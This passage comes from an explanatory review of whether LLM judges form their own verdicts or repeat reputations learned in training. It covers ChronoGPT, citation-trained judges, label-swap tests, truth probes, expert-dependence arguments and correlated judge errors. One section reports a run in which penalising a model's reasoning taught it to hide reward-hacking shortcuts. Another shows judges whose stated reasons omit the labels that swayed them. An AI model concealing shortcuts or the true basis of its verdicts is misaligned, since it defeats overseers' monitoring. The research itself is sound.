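Training a model only on text up to a certain date excludes all later discussion without anyone having to identify it. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced two families of models trained this way, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, mainly so that economists could test forecasts on past data using models that hadn't been trained on text about what happened next. An instruction-following version of ChronoGPT now exists for every year from 1999 to 2024.

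Such a model should know nothing about later events, and a simple test supports this. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) had models name the winners of US presidential elections. The 1999 model correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 but got all five later elections in the test wrong, answering "Bill Clinton" for both 2000 and 2008. However, its answer for 2020 began with "Obama", a name unlikely to come from text written by 1999. The prompt may have contained the name, or some later text may have been included in the training data, since recorded publication dates are sometimes wrong, according to the paper.

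A stated cutoff can also be inaccurate for a particular topic. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) compares models with different cutoffs on documents from the committee that sets US interest rates. The developers of one model, OLMo 2, give a cutoff of December 2023, but in the part of its training text that the researchers could search, the committee's documents stop in November 2022. To find out whether a model could have been trained on a paper's reviews, a researcher should therefore look for reviews of that kind in the training text, if that text is public.

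Yearly models could show how a verdict changes as a reputation does. Suppose psychologists admired an experiment until several teams failed to replicate it in 2015. The 2013 and 2017 models are both given the original paper, which doesn't mention the failures. If the 2017 model scores it much lower, but both models give about the same scores to similar papers whose reputations didn't change, the later discussion is the likely cause. Comparing a novel's scores before and after publication would be less informative, because the novel itself may enter the training text along with its reviews.

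The main obstacle is that these models are weak. ChronoGPT has about 1.5 billion parameters, and a model of that size probably can't judge a psychology paper at all. Larger historical models are also far behind modern ones. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text, did best when the test only compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers. When models had to write their answers, its chat version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions, against 94.4 for the modern Kimi K3. Talkie-1930 could judge a novel from 1950 without having been trained on any reviews of it, but its judgment might have little value.

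### Tracing a verdict back to its sources

The methods so far require training a model, or finding one trained in the right way. A researcher can also take an existing model and search its training text for documents that might explain a verdict.

The simplest way to check whether a model copied its verdict is to search the training text for it. If a model calls a paper's experiments "clean but narrow" and a review in its training text contains the same words, the model may have copied them, or it may have read the paper and chosen an obvious phrase. Finding no match also proves little, since a model can repeat a verdict in different words.

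Counting documents on a larger scale has the same weakness. Ceron and colleagues, who found a close match between the politics of training texts and of models, calculated the stance of a text collection on an issue as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents, the stance is 0.5. The same measure would work for favorable and unfavorable reviews of a book. It depends on a model to classify the documents, and on average about 77% of the labels that their classifier assigned were correct.

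*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) examined which news sources models prefer and found that these preferences didn't match how often each source's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". This is weak evidence that training text doesn't matter, because a document may mention a newspaper's standards to criticize them. The models' training data also weren't public, so the researchers searched other collections that probably overlap with them.

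Influence methods ask a more relevant question, which is how the model's output would change if a particular document had been missing from its training:

influence = ln P(output, trained with the document) − ln P(output, trained without it)

Retraining a large model for every document would be far too expensive, so these methods estimate the difference mathematically from the finished model. To study a verdict, they should be applied to the score, not the accompanying explanation, because a review might make the words "clean but narrow" more likely without affecting whether the model gives the paper an 8 or a 4.

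Even an accurate estimate needs interpretation. If the most influential document is a guide that explains why papers need fair baselines, the verdict is still the model's own assessment. High influence from a review of the paper itself would suggest that the verdict is secondhand. But models also learn general standards from reviews, so the researcher should check whether that review influences verdicts about other papers just as strongly. If it does, its effect probably isn't specific to this paper's reputation. Tracing is therefore most useful for finding reviews to add or remove in a proper experiment.

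### A judge trained on citations

Some developers want a model to learn the community's verdict. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2.1 million papers and formed 720,341 pairs. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They trained their model, SciJudge, to choose the more cited paper based on the titles, abstracts and publication dates. It writes out its reasoning before choosing, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its choice is right.

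The tests count an answer as correct only if the model chooses the right paper in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%, and a model that always chooses the first paper would score 0%. A small Qwen model scored 5% before training, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 62% after, so part of its gain must come from no longer favoring one position. The largest Qwen3 version improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%.

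SciJudge has learned something general from the titles and abstracts, and memory of famous papers can't explain its improvement. On papers from 2025, which came out after the period the training pairs covered, the same model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. The gains also held for papers that appeared after the release of SciJudge's base models. The improvement remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member, and also when both were on closely related topics. Versions trained only on computer science also got better at mathematics and physics.

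Tong and colleagues define scientific taste partly as the ability to judge a paper's potential impact, and they define impact as the citations a paper can expect. By that definition, predicting citations well is good judgment. But the model's task is to pick the paper with more citations, and in one published example its reasoning refers to "citation momentum" and how quickly each topic is likely to go out of date. That is a sensible way to predict popularity, but a paper with an exciting, false result may deserve both a high citation prediction and a low rating for soundness.

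The results on other measures don't show whether SciJudge learned to recognize merit or what is fashionable. After training on citations alone, the largest Qwen3 version improved by 11.8 percentage points at choosing the paper with better review scores at ICLR, and by 8.2 points at choosing the one with more online attention. Either kind of learning could improve its predictions of citations, review scores and online attention, if reviewers, citing authors and people online share the same tastes. Citations are a form of reputation, and training a model to predict them doesn't reward it for separating merit from the shared error e when both can be detected from the abstract.

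The researchers also used a smaller SciJudge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When an ordinary Qwen model replaced SciJudge as the judge during training, the figure was 73.0%, so SciJudge's training on citations accounts for only part of the success. Nobody has tested whether the ideas work in practice.

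The most useful test would use pairs of papers in which the less cited paper is the better one. One paper might have many citations and a result that later failed to replicate, while the other has few citations and a result that held up. A researcher could ask SciJudge and the model it was trained from which paper is more likely to be sound. If SciJudge chooses the failed result more often, training on citations has taught it to prefer popularity over soundness.

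## Can a model's explanations or its internals show which it is doing?

Asking a model why it gave a paper an 8 is much easier than training several copies of the model on different texts, and the model will nearly always give a reason. But that reason is useful only if it reflects what produced the score.

### Reasons that leave out the label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges mention a label that has changed their verdicts. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories, and to briefly explain each choice. Below the texts, the prompt added a sentence about each one, for instance that the first was from 2025 and the second from 1950. They then swapped these sentences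 and asked again.

The shift is the difference between two rates. If a judge chooses the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when its label reads 2025, and in 40 when it reads 1950, the shift is 20 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel, so more than 20 verdicts may have changed. The table gives the results for stories with two sets of labels, one for the date and one for whether a person or a language model wrote the story.

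| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift towards "human" | Reasons mentioning the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the date, but the date appeared in none of the reasons it gave. Someone who read only the reasons would have concluded that the model had compared the stories on their merits.

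On the forum answers, two of the judges mentioned the date more often, Qwen3 in 57% of its reasons and Gemma in 46%, but their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. When the labels described the authors as Black or white, Qwen3 mentioned race in 46% of its reasons on the forum answers, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points.

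The silence is less surprising because the prompt asked for the choice first and the reason second, so the reason can't have led to the choice. Models that claimed to recognize a paper after rating it highly had the same problem. The prompt also asked why the chosen text was better, and a remark about its vivid imagery may be true even if the date decided a close choice. Models that reason before they answer might do better, but Marioriyad and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which such models followed hints in the prompt without acknowledging them.

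One could instead ask a model whether a famous name would change its score. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models are poor at such predictions. Even when models saw the exact questions of an evaluation, the average correlation between their predicted and actual behavior was only 0.24. When they saw a record of their earlier behavior instead, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the other models' behavior from the same records, so those models had no useful private knowledge of themselves. Running the label swap is therefore a better test than asking the model.

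### What can go wrong when training penalizes the reasoning

Results from Google show a risk in trying to fix this by training a judge to explain itself better. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn a high score through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, and developers may penalize them for it. Google studied a run in which training also acted directly on the model's written reasoning.

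Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the beginning of the run and 36.4% at the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

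A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and this model moved towards not mentioning them. The run was small and separate from Google's products, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But the same could happen to a judge. If a developer penalizes every review that mentions a paper's awards, the judge may stop mentioning them but still give award winners higher scores. Its reviews would then look like those of a judge that ignores awards.

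### Asking for two opinions

A researcher can also ask the model how good a paper is, ask it in a separate conversation how good most readers think the paper is, and compare the answers. This approach doesn't involve asking the model about itself.

The idea resembles the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 for finding the right answer when most of a crowd is wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

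Suppose 100 reviewers consider whether a proof is correct. Sixty say yes, and on average they expect 85% of the group to say yes. The other forty have found a subtle error. They say no, but they realize that the error is easy to miss, so they expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%

Only 60% said "yes". The group expected 25% to say "no", but 40% did, so the rule selects "no", although a majority vote would select "yes". The rule works here because the people who know the truth also know that others will get it wrong, while those who are wrong don't suspect that they are.

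Prelec's earlier Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, turns the comparison into a payment that rewards people for honest answers. The main part of the payment is

score = ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share of the answer)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. In the example, it is about 74% for "yes" and 22% for "no". Each "yes" scores −0.21 and each "no" scores 0.59. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

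### Applications to language models

Researchers have tried both ideas on language models, mostly with factual questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a natural test because its 817 questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Goel's *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) adapted the rule to the probabilities a model assigns to text. Choosing surprisingly likely answers from GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points. However, this benchmark suits the method, which discounts popularity and so is much less useful on questions where the popular answer is right.

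*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied the rule to groups of newer models and found that it did no better than a majority vote. The paper attributes this to language models being more capable than the human crowds in earlier studies, and so having less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits. Another possibility is that models trained on similar text make the same mistakes, which would leave no better-informed minority for the rule to identify.

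*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies the truth serum to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, and uses many answers from one model as the crowd. The model receives a true/false question along with a user's opinion and answers it many times. Each time, it also predicts what percentage of its other answers will be "true". The truth serum's score is the reward in reinforcement learning, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The share of answers that the model reversed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

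The predictions may not have been essential. Removing the reward for accurate predictions eliminated the improvement, but a related payment scheme that doesn't ask for predictions reproduced it. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the improvement comes from paying more for rarer answers.

More importantly for secondhand verdicts, the predictions are about the model's other answers, not people's opinions. The method tries to recover what the model believes when no user is pressing it, and Mytsyk and colleagues note that this belief may be wrong. If the model believes a story is dull because critics said so, the training would reward it for sticking to the critics' opinion.

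### What a gap between the answers can show

Suppose a model rates a paper 50 times and gives it 4.1 on average. In 50 other conversations, it estimates how readers would rate the paper, and the estimates average 6.0. If the model's own rating only reported what it thinks readers say, the two averages should be about the same. A stable gap of 1.9 points is therefore evidence that something else contributes to its own rating.

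Chat training might cause a gap between the model's own rating of a paper and the rating it attributes to other people, by making the model more critical or more polite whenever someone asks for its own opinion. This would produce a similar gap for every paper, so the researcher should check whether the gap varies from one paper to the next. The model's own rating could also repeat a minority view. If many people have written that a classic is overrated, a model that reports general admiration for the book but calls it overrated may have taken both opinions from those writers.

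The gap between a model's own answer and its prediction of people's answers is more informative when a researcher changes the substance of the question. When GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal, its decisions depended on which precedent it saw, while its predictions of how federal judges would decide hardly changed. If it had been copying a minority opinion, its decisions would have stayed the same too. A researcher could also introduce an error into the proof in a well-known paper, then ask the model again for its own rating and its estimate of readers' opinion of the published version. If the rating drops to 2 and the estimate stays at 6, the rating evidently depends on the proof.

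The absence of a gap proves little, because readers may be right about the paper, in which case a careful model would agree with them. The model may also assume that readers share its opinion, as the 60 reviewers in the example did. This seems especially likely for a new paper, because a model with no reviews to remember has to estimate readers' opinions from the paper itself and may arrive at the same number in the same way.

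### Why human labels can't pick the honest reporter

Comparing two answers still relies on what the model writes. In principle, one could train a second component, like the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, to read the model's internal state and report what the model has worked out. Christiano and colleagues point out that human labels can't ensure the reporter does this. It could become a direct translator, which reports what the system knows, or a human simulator, which reports what people would believe. The two give the same answers where people are right, and the labels favor the simulator where people are wrong.

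Both reporters would still fit the labels equally well if we added a million more cases that people certainly got right. Which reporter training produces then depends on something other than the labels, such as which is simpler. Christiano and colleagues worry that the simulator could be simpler if the system represents the world in a way that is hard to translate into human terms.

The same argument applies to an LLM judge that has found a subtle flaw in an admired paper. Reviewers who missed the flaw would label the paper sound, so training on their labels penalizes a reporter that mentions it. Training may not produce a simulator, but good performance on the labeled cases can't rule one out.

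### Looking for truth without labels

If labels are the problem, one could try to find the model's beliefs without them, as Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turn a yes/no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They run a language model on both and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A probe, here a simple classifier, uses the activations to give each statement a probability of being true.

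Nobody tells the probe which statement is true. Its training relies on the fact that exactly one of them should be. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, the training minimizes

loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would make the first term zero but add 0.25 to the loss. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, the loss is zero.

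Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. They also remained accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to give wrong answers. This suggests that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give.

However, a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. Suppose the prompt includes the opinion of a character called Alice, and a probe gives 1 to the statement Alice agrees with and 0 to the other. That probe also has zero loss. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features of this kind satisfy the loss equally well. When they added a randomly chosen opinion from Alice to questions about whether a film review was positive, the probes often detected her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

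A probe for "critics consider this proof sound" gives 1 to one statement and 0 to its opposite, just as a probe for "this proof is sound" does, so this pattern can't distinguish the two. Burns has argued that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then decide which represents the model's own view. To decide, they would need cases where the model's view and the critics' view differ, such as an admired paper with a proof that the researchers have broken.

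Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined probes on 16 open models and three new datasets. Common methods did not find a reliable direction for truth in the activations that carried over to other settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. The models also represented truth and falsehood asymmetrically, and had a third kind of signal for statements that were neither true nor false. The loss above pushes every pair towards one true and one false statement, so it has no place for this third kind, which may well include "This story is moving".

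### Signs of recall inside a model

Other researchers look for internal differences between remembering an answer and working it out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features that represent Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore reached "Austin" by combining two remembered facts rather than recalling a finished answer.

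The same study compared the model's explanation of a sum with its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the approximate total along one path and determined the last digit along another. But when asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned one way to add and, from people's explanations, a different way to explain addition.

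Lindsey and colleagues also found features that respond to familiar names. By default, the model tends to say it can't answer a question about a person, and these features suppress that tendency. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one he hadn't written. It seems to have recognized the name without remembering the papers. A similar signal for familiar works could help test whether a judge recognizes an untitled story, even when the judge denies it. It would not show whether the judge remembers the story or its reviews, or whether either affects the score.

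In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong and colleagues compared activations on questions that mainly require memory with activations on questions that mainly require reasoning. The two groups differed along one direction, and shifting a model's activations along it changed how well the model did on each kind of question. Such groups also tend to differ in subject, since memory questions are typically about history or law and reasoning questions about mathematics. It is therefore hard to know how much of the direction reflects subject, although the effect of shifting the activations suggests that it reflects more than that.

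In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues removed parts of a model's weights that seemed to serve mainly for reciting training text. The edited model recited much less. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but remained nearly as good at logical reasoning and at answering questions whose answers were in the prompt. One could have a model score a famous paper before and after such an edit, but a drop in the score would be hard to interpret because the edit might also have removed facts the model needs to assess the paper.

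These three studies tested models on facts, sums, recited text and standard test questions. None examined whether a model's opinion of a paper or a story comes from other people's opinions, and their methods may not transfer easily to that question. A model that forms its own judgment of a paper still has to recall what a fair baseline is, while a model that predicts the critics' verdict may reason at length about what they would dislike. An internal sign of recall could therefore appear in the first model but not the second.

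A more specific experiment would use the two copies of a model that had read opposite invented reviews of the same story. The researcher could look for activations that differ between the copies only when they read this story, and transfer them from one copy to the other. If the second copy's score moved towards the first's, those activations would carry the effect of the reviews. The researcher could then check whether similar activations appear when an ordinary model judges a famous story.

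## When is a secondhand verdict worth less than a fresh one?

The value of a secondhand verdict depends on how good the original opinions were and on what the person asking already knows. Suppose a model's score of 8 for a paper came from the paper's reviews. The score might still be right. The reviewers spent hours on the paper, so someone who only wants to know whether to read it loses little by getting their opinion through the model. But an editor who already has the reviews learns nothing new by asking the model for another opinion.

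Some researchers see a deeper problem, which is that a model reproducing learned associations isn't judging at all.

### Rating news sites

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on matters such as whether they correct errors and disclose their owners. Each model labeled 2,286 English-language news sites reliable or unreliable, based on their homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, of which GPT-4o mini labeled 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this error more often on right-leaning sites than on others.

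The researchers then tested recall by giving the models only each site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash got an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when given the page. GPT-4o mini got 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the page. These scores are less impressive next to a simple baseline. If F1 was calculated for one of the two labels, as is usual, a model that gave every site that label would score 0.65 or 0.68, depending on the label. Still, both models could clearly recall something about many of the sites.

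In a second experiment, 50 people and a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure for Italian sites. They picked and ranked five of six criteria, looked at each site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also usually ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, while the people rarely chose it and cared more about tone and writing.

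Loru and colleagues conclude that models may rely on word associations and statistical expectations where people reason about content. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. "Where a human judges, a model correlates," one of the researchers behind the term writes more bluntly in a Scientific American essay.

The experiments leave several gaps in this argument. For one, they provide no evidence that the models still relied on memory when they had the page, and a recall probe can't provide it. Showing one site's page under another site's address would test this more directly.

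The argument also depends on people judging by a better method than the models do. Loru and colleagues inferred how the models judged from the models' keywords and rankings of criteria, and assumed that people who put accuracy first had reasoned about the content. The comparison covers only 27 sites, because others blocked the agents, and the people's verdicts on those 27 hardly matched NewsGuard's. Professional fact-checkers look at who owns a site, so in that respect the agents chose more expert criteria than the people did.

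News sites are also a poor test for failures of judgment, because a site's reliability depends mostly on its record. A dishonest publisher can design a respectable homepage, so someone who remembers that a site has published hoaxes has better evidence than someone who reads only today's headlines.

The blunt version of the claim doesn't fit the earlier experiments well either. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all of the research plans that researchers had altered so that the experiments didn't fit the hypotheses. If that also counts as correlation, the word no longer distinguishes a model that checks a plan from one that repeats an opinion about it.

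### Learning from weak players

People also get their standards and many of their verdicts from others. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a study on it, so learning from others can't by itself make a verdict worthless.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model trained on people's choices can do better than the best of those people. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move in games that people had played online. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500. The models saw lists of moves, but not the board or the players' ratings.

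When the models almost always played the move they gave the highest probability, the first two reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. Those ratings are modest, but both models played better than anyone whose games they were trained on.

Suppose that, in some position, each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, none of them more than 10% of the time. A model that chooses each move as often as the players do will also find the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a model can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. But a model that always picks the players' most common move, as if by a vote, will find the best move every time.

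Now suppose 60% of the players fall into the same trap. The model that imitates their frequencies falls into it 60% of the time, and the one that picks the most common move falls into it every time. Falling into the trap is an example of the shared error e in the earlier formula for reputation.

The third model didn't surpass 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to remove. The moves in the researchers' data did become less varied as the rating limit rose. The researchers also stress that the effect only removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

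A model that has learned from a thousand reviews of a novel could rate it more accurately than almost any single reviewer, provided the reviewers made different mistakes. A fresh verdict from a careless reader or a weak model could easily be worse.

### Why a follower's agreement adds nothing

A verdict can be accurate and still be useless as a second opinion. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks what a layperson should conclude when several apparent experts agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are right exactly as often as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru's opinion gains nothing from hearing that one follower or a thousand agree. The same is true of a rumor when everyone who repeats it has only heard it from someone else.

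Goldman's argument uses probabilities. Let H be a claim, such as that a proof is correct, and suppose expert X believes it. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If X believes 90% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones, the ratio is 3. Someone who started out at 50% should then put the probability of H at 75%. If a second person, Y, agrees with X, this multiplies the ratio by

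P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

A blind follower always agrees, so this factor is 1/1 and the probability stays at 75%. The same happens if Y adopts 80% of X's beliefs regardless of whether they are true, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 20% when X is wrong, the factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the probability rises to about 92%.

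When Y agrees with X, the value of Y's verdict depends on whether Y might have caught X's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y can reach the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y can start from X's reasons, look for objections that X hadn't considered, and find that they fail. Similarly, a model could read a paper without relying on the reviews, or take a reviewer's claim that a lemma holds and check the lemma.

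Goldman discusses the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we may treat experts' opinions as independent, and count them, unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman doubts this because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. Language models also share influences, because their training texts overlap.

Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection in 2013, which Barnett describes and answers in *Belief Dependence* (2019). In Barnett's example, someone cheating on a logic exam sees that Anna has one answer and that Beth and Chad have another. All three are about equally good at logic, but Chad copied from Beth, so it seems that his answer shouldn't count. Lackey replies that this depends on how he copied. If he double-checked Beth's answer, his agreement gives it some support. Even if he only considered whether Beth was reliable before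 he copied, he has provided some evidence about her. If he copied blindly, Lackey argues, we can dismiss his answer because he wasn't forming beliefs rationally, without needing any principle about dependence.

Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from how the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. Dawn says one chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion they already knew. This account also fits Lackey's examples, since nobody could be certain in advance that Chad's check would confirm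 Beth's answer.

The chicken case also applies to fresh verdicts from language models. Ten models might each read the same unpublished paper and judge it by its contents. If all ten have learned to take a large table of results as a sign of good work, a weak paper with a large table will mislead all of them. Their ten verdicts are then worth little more than one, even though each is the model's own assessment.

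### How many opinions do ten judges give?

A more accurate verdict can be worth less as a second opinion. For example, the editor might have an average of reviews whose error has a standard deviation of 1 point. Model A repeats that average exactly, so its error is the same. Model B reads the paper itself, and its error has a standard deviation of 2 points but is unrelated to the reviewers' errors. Averaging the reviews with A's verdict leaves the error at 1 point, while giving the reviews a weight of 0.8 and B's verdict a weight of 0.2 reduces it to 0.89. The editor should therefore choose B if she already has the reviews, and A if she can see only one model's verdict and no reviews.

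The same reasoning applies to a panel of LLM judges. Suppose k judges score the same papers, each judge's errors have the variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score's error is then

σ²·(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent judges.

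| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel, so a correlation of 0.6 limits it to about 1.7. A developer who goes from ten such judges to a hundred pays ten times as much for almost no improvement. Replacing a few judges with ones that make different mistakes would help more. The formula assumes equally accurate judges whose scores are averaged, so it is only a rough guide for majority votes on yes/no questions.

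### How similar are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

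The 60% is an agreement rate, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. A third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, gives a closer match. Kim and colleagues rated some of the pairs by hand and subtracted their ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, ten judges would count as 1.5.

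That number is probably too pessimistic. If the person who rated a résumé was too harsh, every model appears too generous on it, which raises the measured correlation between the models' errors. In an extreme case, if the models were fully independent and the human ratings were as noisy as theirs, the correlation would be 0.5, and ten judges would appear to be worth only 1.8.

Shared mistakes also affect how models grade each other. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark it as correct when another model gives it, so the judges in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Its measure of similarity is the agreement between two models' answers, including wrong ones, minus the agreement expected from independent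 models of the same accuracy. Across nine judges, similarity had an average correlation of 0.84 with the scores. Good models resemble good judges partly because both are often right, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy.

In a study by Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models gained more on tasks where the strong and weak models differed more.

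Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, created a shared source on purpose. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two smaller models, the "students", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other. If GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that same student in 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

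| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Judges usually favored their own students, although the students had learned only from the judge's answers, not its verdicts. The scores near zero in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged fairly, or that their preferences are so similar that each favored the other's student as much as its own, which this measure wouldn't detect. Li and colleagues found the bias strongest on subjective questions, which is worrying for verdicts on stories and arguments because there is no answer key to reveal it.

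### What agreement can't reveal

If two models both call a proof sound, they may each have checked it, or they may have repeated the same praise. An invented example with 1,000 yes/no questions shows that more agreement doesn't tell us which happened. In the example, one pair of judges makes independent errors, and the other pair's errors have a correlation of 0.6.

| | Independent pair | Dependent pair |
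|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 96.3% | 90% |
| Questions with the same answer | 928 | 928 |
| Both right | 927 | 864 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 64 |

Only someone who knows the correct answers can distinguish the pairs, by seeing that the first pair is almost never wrong together.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on this idea. Correct answers coincide simply because they are correct, so they look at mistakes, and give more weight to mistakes on easy questions. Their first measure is the average of

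easiness × (1 if both models fail, otherwise 0 − p₁·p₂)

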